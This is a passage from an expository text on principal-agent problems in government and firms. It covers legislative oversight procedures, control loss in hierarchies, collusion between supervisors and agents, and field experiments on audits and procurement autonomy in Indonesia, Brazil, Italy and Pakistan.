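Congress can also save time by regulating how an agency makes decisions. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed this argument in 1987. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to announce that it is considering a new rule, invite comments and explain how its decision follows from the evidence. It therefore cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has organised supporters. Politicians also learn from the comments who would be angry about a rule, while they still have time to stop it.

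The procedures can favour particular groups, which McCubbins calls "stacking the deck". Long hearings and strict standards of evidence help those who can afford lawyers. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, which gave environmental groups an early say and more opportunities to sue. McCubbins credits the Act with effectively stopping construction of new nuclear plants in the United States, though rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

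The burden of proof may be the most powerful of these tools. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead had to prove that a new chemical was dangerous before regulating it. Few new drugs reached the American market each year. McCubbins wrote in the late 1990s that the EPA had been unable to regulate any of the 50,000 chemicals potentially covered by the act, except those that posed an imminent risk. Congress had largely determined both outcomes without ruling on individual drugs or chemicals. It changed the chemicals law in 2016, and the EPA must now review each new chemical before a company can sell it.

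Courts do much of the enforcement, because people can sue an agency that breaks its procedures. Procedures can also keep an agency loyal to the coalition that created it long after that coalition has lost power, which hinders later legislators.

It is less clear that procedures give legislators what they want. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Steven Balla studied the comments on a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. If the procedure had given Congress control, the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors the reform was meant to help. Instead, it was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall. Balla concludes that this procedure did not give Congress influence over the agency, but he does not conclude that Congress had little influence overall.

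### Rival bureaus

Niskanen preferred to have bureaus compete. Suppose a second bureau can also resurface a mile for 60. If the first offers 80 miles for 4,800, the second can offer 40 miles for 2,500 and leave the legislature 700 better off. The first can then offer 40 miles for 2,450, and the bidding can continue until the price reaches the true cost of 2,400. The legislature doesn't have to work out that cost because the bureaus reveal it by competing. Niskanen therefore thought that reformers who merge agencies with similar duties make government less efficient.

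Competition between bureaus requires some duplication, and two bureaus may quietly agree to divide the work instead. Niskanen proposed something like antitrust law to prevent this. The legislature must also be able to compare what the bureaus produce, which is easier for miles of road than for diplomacy.

Niskanen also proposed hiring private firms, but a single contractor can be worse than a single bureau. If a private monopolist knows how much the legislature values roads, it will charge 80 a mile for 20 miles and make a profit of 400. Under the same flat-price system, the budget-maximising bureau supplied 40 miles at 60 a mile. Miller and Moe conclude that a bureau is usually better when there is only one supplier, because a contractor wants profit while a budget-maximising bureau wants to do more work. A bureau that wants slack would behave just like the contractor.

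These controls make very different demands on a legislature's time.

| Control | Legislature's own time | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | High every year | Committees and their staff |
| Complaints | Low until someone complains | Affected people, interest groups and the press |
| Administrative procedures | High when writing the law, low afterwards | Agencies, interest groups and courts |
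| Competition between bureaus | Moderate, to compare results and move budgets | Rival bureaus |

The controls that take legislators less effort shift much of the work to other people. An agency that spends two years responding to comments on a rule is using public money, even if legislators spend no time on it. Congress also relies on others for monitoring it would otherwise do itself, such as the inspectors general who audit departments from within. Determining what these audits achieve requires field studies.

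### Why bureaus rely on rules

Niskanen also suggested paying the top 5 per cent of a bureau's staff more if they delivered the same output on a smaller budget. Governments rarely use incentives this strong. The road bureau's managers could earn their bonus by laying thinner asphalt, and the legislature would still count the same number of miles.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in 1991 with their *multitask model*. An agent divides her effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. If he pays for what he can measure, she shifts effort away from the rest.

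Suppose an official in a benefits office will willingly work 30 hours a week for a fixed salary. She does not mind how she divides her time, so she follows the office's guidance and spends 15 hours deciding claims and 15 helping people with complicated cases. The office can count the claims she decides but cannot tell how much help she gives. Both tasks are essential, so suppose the value of her work is the product of the hours she spends on each, or 15 × 15 = 225.

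The office now offers a bonus for each claim she decides. An hour of either task is equally tiring, so even a small bonus leads her to spend every hour on claims. She works 40 hours, and the value of her work falls to 40 × 0 = 0. An official who cares about her clients would not go that far, but if she spends 35 hours on claims and 5 on helping people, the value is still only 35 × 5 = 175, although she works ten hours more than before.

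The office may therefore do best to pay a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks. One official could decide simple claims and earn a bonus, while another handles complicated ones on a fixed salary.

Their model also explains why organisations with weak incentives tend to have many rules. An official on a fixed salary may be tempted to spend the afternoon on a private business. A firm that pays its sales staff by commission can let them decide whether an afternoon off is worth the lost income. The benefits office cannot raise the reward for its work without distorting that work, so it restricts the alternatives by setting fixed hours and forbidding second jobs. Such restrictions make more sense the harder the work is to measure.

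Khalil and colleagues explain why weak incentives can also spread to the contracts officials offer to others. In their model, a funding body cannot observe what an agency produces, so it can control the official in charge only through the size of her budget. She values the agency's output plus *k* times any leftover money, which she can use for her own purposes. An environmentalist running the EPA might have a *k* of zero, while an official with a *k* of one values a leftover dollar as much as a dollar's worth of output.

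An official with a high *k* would like to give her contractors strong incentives to cut costs, because she keeps the savings. The funding body expects this and gives her a smaller budget, so she has less to save and weakens the incentives. A devoted official also offers weak incentives, because she cares little about savings, but the funding body prefers her and gives her a larger budget. Stricter accountability may even benefit officials, because a legislature that worries less about losing money will entrust them with more of it. Jensen and Meckling's manager offers to pay for a bond for much the same reason.

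### Whether anyone wants to oversee

These controls work only if someone uses them. McCubbins reports an explanation by Louis Fisher, a scholar of Congress, for why members may not bother. Everyone benefits from good oversight, but only the member who does the work spends the time and effort. For example, a legislator who spends a month examining how an agency buys its computers may save the public millions without winning any votes.

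Party loyalty can also discourage oversight. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, find that congressional committees pay less attention to overseeing the executive when their own party holds the White House. Committees may have less reason to worry about drift under such a president, but theft and poor work are just as harmful.

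Congress does oversee agencies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe the belief that committees are unwilling to monitor agencies as a misperception, and Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, find that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Brian Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he considers Congress poorly designed for it. But Congress seems to focus its oversight where it is politically rewarding, which may not be where agencies waste the most.

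A legislature that monitors its agents closely can make them behave worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, discuss a transport secretary who must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. The president cannot tell whether the cameras are worthwhile and judges the secretary by her decision. If the president thinks that good secretaries are tough on car makers, a secretary who has found that the cameras are not worth their cost may require them anyway, even though she would have made the better decision if no one had been judging her.

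Terry Moe, who wrote the 1983 critique of Niskanen with Gary Miller, calls the progress of research on delegation astonishing in *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012). But he argues that technical questions have come to dominate the field and have pushed fundamental features of bureaucracy aside. The spatial models partly support his criticism, because they reduce an agency to a preferred policy and some private information, and assume that the legislature designs the arrangement to suit itself.

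Moe had questioned that assumption in earlier work. In 1989 he argued that American agencies are often badly designed on purpose, because a law's opponents demand cumbersome procedures in exchange for letting it pass. A slow agency may therefore be doing what some of its creators intended, so its slowness is not evidence of shirking. In 2006 he pointed out that public employees also vote. He found that Californian teachers who lived in the district where they worked were much more likely than other residents to vote in its school board elections, and so helped to choose the people who were supposed to supervise them.

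## What happens to control when the overseers are agents too?

A legislature saves time by leaving audits to inspectors general, who are agents hired to watch other agents. The inspectors may be lazy, or too friendly with the officials they inspect, so someone has to check on them too. Every organisation too big for one person to supervise has this problem. Economists use the term *control loss* for the fall in a principal's influence over outcomes as decisions pass to agents or through layers of them.

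### Losing a little at every layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss limits how large a firm can grow. In the simplest version of his model, every boss has the same span of control, *s*, and each step down the hierarchy preserves only a fraction *a* of the output that the owner intended. If there are *n* layers, counting the owner as the first and the workers as the last, then

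output = (*as*)^(*n* − 1)

Suppose the owner of a cleaning company has five managers, each manager has five supervisors and each supervisor has five cleaners. Here *s* is 5, *n* is 4 and there are 125 cleaners. If *a* is 0.9, each step loses a tenth and output is 4.5³, or about 91. The 125 cleaners therefore do as much as 91 would under perfect control, which is 73 per cent of the possible output.

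Now suppose a cleaner's full output is worth $80,000 a year, a cleaner earns $40,000 and each layer earns 20 per cent more than the one below. The table shows the company's profit after paying everyone, including the owner.

| Layers | Cleaners | Share of output that survives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 90% | $112,000 |
| 3 | 25 | 81% | $322,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 73% | **$733,000** |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | −$64,000 |

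The owner should stop at four layers. With a fifth, she would pay 625 cleaners and get the work of 410.

She could remove a layer by giving every boss a wider span, but each boss would then have less time for each subordinate. Williamson allowed for this in a second version of the model, where *a* falls as the span grows. He used the formula *a* = *e*^(−*ks*²), where a larger *k* means that control falls faster. If *k* is set so that *a* is still 0.9 at a span of five, a company with three layers and spans of 11 would have 121 cleaners, almost as many as before, and only 12 bosses instead of 31, but it would produce just 36 per cent of the possible output.

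Williamson supported the idea of control loss with experiments in which people pass a message along a chain. Much of the message is lost, though each person believes they passed on everything important. Mookherjee points out that the model does not explain the loss. It takes *a* as given, so an owner cannot use it to work out how to raise *a*.

### Why the losses need not add up

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz tried to derive loss of control from the incentives of workers and supervisors. Surprisingly, they found that it need not limit the size of the firm.

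In their model, supervisors dislike work as much as everyone else. Each divides his time equally among his subordinates, and the more time he spends on each, the more likely he is to find out how much that person worked. The firm docks the pay of anyone it knows to have slacked and pays everyone else in full. Workers don't know in advance when their supervisor will be watching.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning company starts by supervising ten cleaners herself. Each of them works 80 per cent of the time, does $40,000 worth of cleaning a year and costs her $30,000. Her profit is $100,000, twice the $50,000 that her own full-time cleaning would be worth.

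She now hires ten supervisors on the same terms and watches them as she watched the cleaners. They have the same incentives the cleaners had, so they also work 80 per cent of the time. A supervisor who works 80 per cent of the time can watch eight cleaners as closely as she watched ten, so his cleaners have the same incentives as hers did and work just as hard.

Each group of eight cleaners brings in $80,000 more than it costs. After paying the supervisor $30,000, the owner keeps $50,000, so her profit from ten groups is $500,000. She can repeat this by adding a second layer of supervisors, which would give her 640 cleaners and a profit of $3.7 million. The same argument works for any number of layers, provided the owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing the work herself.

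The supervisors do slack, so the owner has to hire more of them. But their slacking does not make the cleaners slack more, so the cleaners work 80 per cent of the time however many layers of supervisors are above them. In Williamson's model, each new layer would reduce the cleaners' output further.

### When workers know the timetable

The result changes if workers know exactly when someone is watching, because they will work only then. A supervisor who watches for four days a week can get at most four days of cleaning in total, whether he watches one cleaner for all four days or eight cleaners for half a day each.

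The supervisors also work only while someone is watching them. If the owner can supervise five days a week, she gets at most five days of supervision from the layer below, and so at most five days of cleaning. Adding layers cannot increase this total. She could do as much cleaning herself without paying anyone.

The company can grow again if supervisors can sometimes surprise workers. One supervisor who might appear at any moment can keep several people working, even if he spends no more time watching than before. Announced checks are more useful in practice than in this model, because a supervisor can also inspect finished work. A cleaner who knows about Friday's inspection can empty the bins on Thursday night, but he may not be able to hide months of neglect.

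### Restoring a limit

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches. In his model, a worker loses all his pay if his supervisor catches him doing less than he should. A supervisor with *s* subordinates catches each shirker with probability 1/*s*, so the firm has to pay *s* times the amount that would just compensate the worker for his effort. A wide span of control is therefore expensive, for the same reason that shirking was expensive to deter in the second shop.

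Qian also assumed that output depends on the workers' effort multiplied by the effort of every manager above them. In the cleaning company with ten supervisors, 80 cleaners would then produce 0.8 × 0.8 of their full output instead of 0.8. This is worth $2.56 million, less than the company's wage bill of $2.7 million. The owner could reduce the loss by adjusting pay and the number of people each manager supervises, but as long as no one works all the time, output per cleaner shrinks towards zero as she adds layers, which limits the company's size. If employees could only work all the time or not at all, the owner would make them all work, no output would be lost at each layer, and the limit would disappear.

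In the best hierarchy, effort and wages fall from top to bottom. A 1 per cent increase in effort raises output equally at any layer, but the firm has to pay far fewer people for it at the top.

Mookherjee does not think Qian's model solves the puzzle. It is unclear why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the people he supervises. Managers may do other useful things, such as planning, but the model does not include them. Like Williamson, Qian gets a limit by assuming an unexplained loss at each layer.

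Other attempts to make the model more realistic set no limit on the firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz had assumed that a boss can find out how hard a supervisor works. Datta (1996) assumed that the boss can't, and judges the supervisor by what his workers produce. The replication argument still held under plausible conditions. Tsumagari (1999) gave supervisors overlapping territories and compared their reports, which also allowed unlimited growth. Mookherjee concluded in 2009 that economists still had no workable model in which supervision and collusion determine the size and structure of firms.

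A more recent explanation for limiting the number of layers concerns decisions rather than effort. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, assume that managers enjoy making decisions and may keep some they ought to delegate. In their example, a university is hiring an economics professor for its business school. The head of the school's economics division always knows enough to choose, but the school's dean and the university's president often do not. A dean who knows little can leave the choice to the division head, whose aims are fairly close to the dean's. But if the president leaves it to the dean, the dean may pass it on to the division head, whose aims are much further from the president's. The president is therefore more likely than the dean to keep a decision he knows little about, and the university may do better to let the school decide for itself.

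### When the supervisor takes a bribe

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly what they see. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that a supervisor and an agent may instead collude against the principal. He published a formal model of such collusion in 1986.

In the model, the agent knows whether conditions make his job easy or hard, and the principal does not. The agent can therefore do an easy job, claim it was hard and keep the difference. The principal hires a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of the true conditions. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot fake it.

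Suppose the cleaning company uses independent crews, which visit each building 20 times a month. Half of the buildings are easy to clean and cost the crew $500 a visit, while the rest are awkward and cost $600. Only the crew knows which is which, so the owner pays $12,000 a month for each building, and the crew makes an extra $2,000 a month on each easy one.

A supervisor charges $300 a building to look for proof that the building is easy. Suppose for simplicity that he always finds proof when the building is easy. If he is honest, the owner saves $2,000 on half of the buildings, an average of $1,000 a building, and is $700 a building better off after paying him.

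But the crew can offer the supervisor $1,000 to keep quiet. If he accepts, the crew keeps the other $1,000 and the owner pays $12,300 to have an easy building cleaned.

The owner can respond by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing what he finds. The crew would pay up to $2,000 for his silence, so the reward has to be at least $2,000, which uses up everything she saves on an easy building. She can recover some of this by lowering his salary, because he now expects to earn an average of $1,000 a building in rewards. If he did not mind risk, he would pay her $700 a building to have the job, and she would do as well as with an honest supervisor. A supervisor who dislikes risk would pay less. If he could not pay at all, she could only cut his salary to zero, which would leave her no better off than without a supervisor.

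She can also reduce what the crew gains by lying. If she orders only 12 visits to any building that seems awkward, a crew that lies about an easy building makes an extra $100 on each of 12 visits instead of 20. The most it would pay for silence falls to $1,200, and so does the reward. But the awkward buildings are then dirtier than they should be. Tirole's principal similarly weakens the agent's incentives, so the agent works less hard than he would if the supervisor were honest.

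Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) show in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that punishing an agent more harshly raises the bribe it will offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If the owner fines a lying crew $3,000 on top of the $2,000 it loses, the crew will pay up to $5,000 for the supervisor's silence.

If most supervisors are honest, the owner may do better to tolerate some bribery. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) examines this possibility. Suppose only one supervisor in ten would take a bribe. To deter that one, the owner has to pay a $2,000 reward for every easy building, whichever supervisor inspects it. Without the reward, the owner loses $2,000 on only one easy building in ten, an average of $200 per easy building.

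The agent may not need to hide anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers agents who pay the supervisor not to inspect. A supervisor who accepts also saves the effort of inspecting.

Tirole thought most bribes inside organisations are favours rather than cash, because money is easier to detect. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about them. In return, the foremen had a quieter workplace. Such favours become easier to exchange the longer people work together. Tirole acknowledges that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it fits the common practice of moving supervisors between posts.

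He also saw collusion as a reason for bureaucratic rules. A foreman may know that a worker has a good excuse for staying at home but have no power to approve the absence. Withholding that power wastes his knowledge, but it also limits the favours he can trade with workers.

### Setting two supervisors against each other

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) shows how two supervisors can check each other, without needing a third to watch the second, a fourth to watch the third, and so on.

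Suppose the owner sends both supervisors to the same building at the same time. If one produces proof and the other says there is none, she rewards the first with $1,100 and gives the second a penalty he would pay $1,100 to avoid. If their reports agree, she pays no reward. To keep its $2,000, the crew must now bribe both supervisors, so it can offer each $1,000. The table shows what a supervisor gains or loses on top of his fee.

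| | The other tells the truth | The other hides the proof |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth | $0 | $1,100 |
| He hides the proof | −$100 | $1,000 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both report honestly and the owner never pays the reward. Her only extra cost is the second $300 fee, so she is still $400 a building better off on average than with no supervisors.

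This method works only if the supervisors cannot talk to each other, and it works less well if the same two meet repeatedly. A large organisation can choose from many supervisors, but a small firm whose only two supervisors have lunch together every day probably cannot rely on it.

The owner could save money by sending the second supervisor to only some of the buildings where the first found nothing. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this can fail no matter how severe the penalty is. If neither supervisor knows whether he is first or second, and each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be exposed. Always telling the second supervisor his position does not help either. He can then demand a larger bribe for not exposing the first, but the first will accept a tiny bribe because he knows the crew can afford to pay off the second.

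Their solution is to tell the second supervisor his position only some of the time, without letting the crew know when. A supervisor who knows he is second knows he can earn a reward by exposing the first, so he will refuse an ordinary bribe. The first supervisor therefore risks punishment. Suppose the owner sends a second supervisor to half of the buildings where the first reports nothing, and tells him his position half the time. A reward of $1,700 and a penalty that a supervisor would pay $4,500 to avoid are then enough to prevent collusion. Because the first supervisor reports honestly, the second visits only a quarter of all buildings.

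Kofman and Lawarrée suggest this method for the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. It was almost impossible for outsiders to investigate misconduct there because the law barred staff from showing them tax returns.

### When outside auditors help

An outside auditor has less reason to protect people she will not meet again, but she usually costs more and may know less about the work. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. They find that the principal may do best by sending external auditors at random.

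Suppose an outside auditor charges $1,500 a building. Sending her to every building would cost more than the average saving of $1,000, but the owner could send her to a random tenth of the buildings where the supervisor reports no proof. A crew that bribes him would have a one in ten chance of losing its $2,000 anyway, so it would offer him at most $1,800. If exposure would cost him a job and reputation he values at $20,000, the risk costs him an average of $2,000, and he will refuse the bribe. Only half of the buildings are awkward, so the outside audits cost an average of $75 a building.

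Outside auditors are most useful when they can verify the inside supervisor's reports and he has a lot to lose. If he could easily find another job, the owner would need to use auditors much more often. Tirole also warns that independent bodies are not foolproof. For example, a special police unit that investigates the police may itself need watching.

### Testing the checker

A supervisor who takes no bribes may still be too lazy to check. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Bob has no reason to check if she pays him a fixed wage, but he can invent discrepancies if she pays him for reporting them.

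In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a discrepancy on those nights and for reporting none on the others. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay.

Suppose Bob needs at least $5 a night to make counting the money worth his trouble, and Ann takes some one night in ten. If he were paid the same amount for every correct report, that amount would have to be $50, because he could say "no discrepancy" without counting and be right 90 per cent of the time. Paying him $50 for finding missing money and about $5.60 for correctly reporting that none is missing would be much cheaper. He would then earn an average of $10 a night by counting, but only $5 by giving the same answer every night without counting.

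Airports similarly test luggage inspectors by adding images of bombs to their screens. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Such tests should also catch an inspector who has taken a bribe not to look.

The method fails if the inspector learns about the test. This is unlikely when Ann takes the money herself, but more likely in another version of Rahman's model, in which the owner secretly tells a worker to slack and checks whether the monitor reports it. The worker could warn the monitor, and then neither would have to make any effort.

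### Surprise and independence before fewer layers

In most of these models, an owner who feels she is losing control would gain more by making checks harder to predict and giving the checkers fewer reasons to protect the people they check than by removing a layer of managers. Even a company with a single layer of supervisors gets only the work they watch if everyone knows the inspection timetable. Cleaners at the bottom of a long chain can work as hard as they would for the owner, provided that inspections are a surprise and the supervisors are honest.

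Layers still matter when information has to travel through them, because messages lose detail on the way up even with surprise visits. Layers can also make collusion harder to detect. Datta sketched an example in which a firm catches colluding supervisors when audits at successive layers contradict each other. Contradictions become less likely as the firm grows, so collusion limits its size. Collusion does not limit the firm's size in Tsumagari's model, where the firm grows sideways and supervisors in neighbouring territories check each other's reports.

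## What have field studies found about audits, pay and autonomy?

If real supervisors take bribes as readily as the one in Tirole's model, hiring more of them may only divide the stolen money among more people. Researchers have tested this in places where governments varied audits, bonuses or discretion, often at random.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that in 2003 were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had about $8,800 to spend, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects, but Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100 per cent in randomly chosen subdistricts. Before building began, the teams there learned that auditors would come and read out their findings at a public meeting.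 *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, notes that people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in every finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. Some material disappears even when everyone is honest, because sand blows off trucks, so he also built four short test roads and recorded how much of the material the engineers failed to find.

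Suppose a village reports buying 100 cubic metres of rock, and engineers estimate from the holes they dug that the road contains 72. If they usually find 90 per cent of the rock in a road built without theft, the village used about 80 cubic metres. Olken's measure of missing spending is the difference between the logarithms of the reported amount and the amount used, which is 0.22, or about 22 per cent.

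Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7 per cent in villages without the extra audits and 19.2 per cent in villages with them. Almost all of the missing spending came from exaggerated quantities, because the prices villages reported were roughly correct.

The main weakness is that the statistical evidence for the roads alone is borderline. When Olken compared villages only within the groups he had used for randomisation, the reduction fell from 8.5 to 4.8 percentage points, and a reduction that small could be due to chance, but this method in effect discards about a quarter of the groups. When he included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was about nine points by either method.

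The audits were worth their cost. Each audit cost about $335, plus $31 of villagers' time, and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimated a net benefit of roughly $250 per village after allowing for the cost of raising taxes and the longer life of a properly built road. He suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might be even better value, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of audits but the deterrent effect probably does not.

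Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors found faults in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. The chance of catching and punishing a thief, which is *p* in the honesty condition, stayed well below one. Audits seem to have worked best where village heads would face an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of spending was missing there.

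Some officials may also have changed how they diverted resources. The auditors did not check who worked on the road, and the audits made the project head's relatives about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, though the officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job properly.

### Asking villagers to do the checking

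Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and village heads usually invite their own supporters. In randomly chosen villages, Olken had 300 or 500 extra invitations sent to the meetings where the team explained its spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent.

The invitations greatly reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. The overall reduction of 1.5 to 3 points could easily be due to chance. Olken's explanation is that workers who expose the theft of their wages get the money back, while the benefit of exposing stolen rocks is a better road that everyone shares.

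Some villages also received anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed them. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project. A legislature that relies on complaints has a similar problem if the agency can influence who complains.

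Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's results in a paper with the same main title, *Monitoring Corruption*, and found that villagers' monitoring may have worked better than he concluded. The table shows average missing spending. Its figures for invitations cover only those that schools distributed, with or without comment forms.

| | No extra audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
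| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

In villages that were not due to be audited, the invitations worked about as well as an audit, but they added nothing in villages that were. People in audited villages were less likely to attend meetings and raise problems, perhaps because they expected the auditors to deal with the problems. This comparison splits the sample into small groups, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the effect of the audits themselves. Still, it suggests that a principal who pays for two kinds of monitoring may get little more than the effect of one.

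### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, the Brazilian government has chosen municipalities for audits by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two in each one, examining how the local government has spent federal money. They read the accounts and visit schools and building sites.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to test whether an audit has a lasting effect. No one can observe corruption in a municipality that has never been audited, so they compared municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some facing their first audit and others audited before. Chance alone had determined which ones had been audited before.

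Avis and colleagues measured loss by counting the irregularities that auditors classified as corruption. In one municipality, for example, the government had received money for school lunches, but one school had served none for a year. Municipalities that had been audited before had about 8 per cent fewer of these irregularities. From a sample of audit reports, Avis and colleagues estimated that municipalities diverted 30 per cent of the money that auditors examined. With average transfers of 15 million reais a year, an 8 per cent reduction in diversion would save about 355,000 reais per municipality.

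Olken's audits reduced missing spending by about 30 per cent, but this is not directly comparable with the 8 per cent reduction in Brazil. Olken compared villages that expected an audit with villages that mostly did not. In Brazil, both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the 8 per cent is only the additional effect of having already been audited. An experiment by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe, is closer to Olken's. The audit agency warned 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the proportion of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

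Avis and colleagues argue that mayors changed after an audit because they had not known the exact odds of one. The number of lotteries varied a great deal from year to year, so mayors learned from experience. Had they known the odds, going through an audit would have given them no reason to change. Mayors also learned from their neighbours. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent.

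Mayors seem to have feared the courts in particular. An audit increased the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20 per cent, and most of this increase was in municipalities that had their own judicial district. In the model Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal consequences explains 72 per cent of the reduction in corruption.

This study's weakness is that it counts a small unexplained withdrawal and a large rigged contract as one irregularity each. The figures also come from the auditors, so mayors who had learned to hide corruption would look honest. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of such hiding and found none.

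The audits may have done less to change the officials who work under the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in the same programme and found a short-run improvement only in management practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Waste that benefits nobody

Avis and colleagues found no sign that audits reduced mismanagement, such as badly stored medical equipment or forms filled in wrongly. The threat of losing their gains has little effect on officials who gained nothing from the mismanagement.

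Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, distinguish two kinds of waste. Active waste is a form of diversion that benefits the official who makes the decision, as when a supplier bribes him. Passive waste does not benefit him, and includes honest error and the cost of bad rules, such as red tape that makes a purchase more expensive.

It is hard to tell from prices alone whether a public body that overpays for paper is corrupt or merely disorganised. Bandiera and colleagues therefore looked at what officials did when they had an alternative. Italy had set up a national agency that negotiated prices for standard goods, and public bodies could buy through it. An official who takes bribes from his usual supplier would lose them by switching to the agency, so he should avoid it, while one who overpays because he is bad at negotiating should be glad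 to use it. If the bodies that pay the most are also the most eager to switch, most of the waste is probably passive.

By this method, passive waste accounted for 83 per cent of the total. Some public bodies paid consistently more than others for equivalent goods, and the differences were related to how each body was governed.

The estimate depends on inferring motives from choices and covers only standard goods. A bribe would be easier to hide in the price of a bridge than in that of a desk, so active waste may be a larger share of spending on construction. A later study of the same agency, *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, found sizable savings even among bodies that did not buy through it. Those bodies may have used the agency's prices to bargain with their own suppliers, which would be an inexpensive way to reduce passive waste.

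### Giving purchasing officers more freedom in Punjab

Checking can itself cause waste. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, each government office has a procurement officer who buys supplies. The officer usually collects three quotations, chooses the cheapest and takes delivery. Before anyone pays the supplier, the officer must send the paperwork to the Accountant General, a separate federal agency with an office in each district. Its staff can approve the payment or ask for more documents, and they can take months to decide.

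This system gave officers more reason to worry about documents than about prices. In a survey, many more officers said that incomplete paperwork would seriously damage their careers than said the same of overpaying. Officers paid very different prices for identical goods. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that they paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the provincial government to test two remedies, more autonomy and performance pay, on about 600 officers in 26 districts. They randomly assigned 148 offices to receive more autonomy, 150 to receive performance pay, 153 to receive both and 136 to receive neither, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments.

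Autonomy consisted of two changes. Each officer received 100,000 rupees in cash, about $1,000 or a tenth of an average budget, to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, the finance department issued a list of the documents that the Accountant General's staff could lawfully demand, so that they could no longer keep asking for more. The officers still had to follow the purchasing rules, and auditors could still examine the cash spending after the year ended. A third planned change, releasing budgets more regularly, could not be carried out.

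Officers in the same district and department competed for performance pay. A committee ranked them by the value for money they had achieved. The top 7.5 per cent received a bonus of two months' salary, the next 22.5 per cent one month's, the next 45 per cent half a month's, and the rest nothing.

The researchers measured loss by the price an officer paid, adjusted for quantity and the exact type of item. Officers entered their purchases in an online system, and the researchers visited offices at random to check the goods against the records, finding no false entries. The main data cover more than 20,000 purchases of 25 common goods, such as printer paper, soap and light bulbs.

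Autonomy reduced the prices officers paid by about 9 per cent. Officers bought the same goods in the same quantities, so they did not save money by choosing worse ones. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the savings from this group of offices could pay for five more schools or 75 more hospital beds. Adding performance pay to autonomy brought no clear further gain.

Performance pay alone reduced prices by about 3 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the reduction is real, the government saved $1.45 for every dollar it spent on bonuses.

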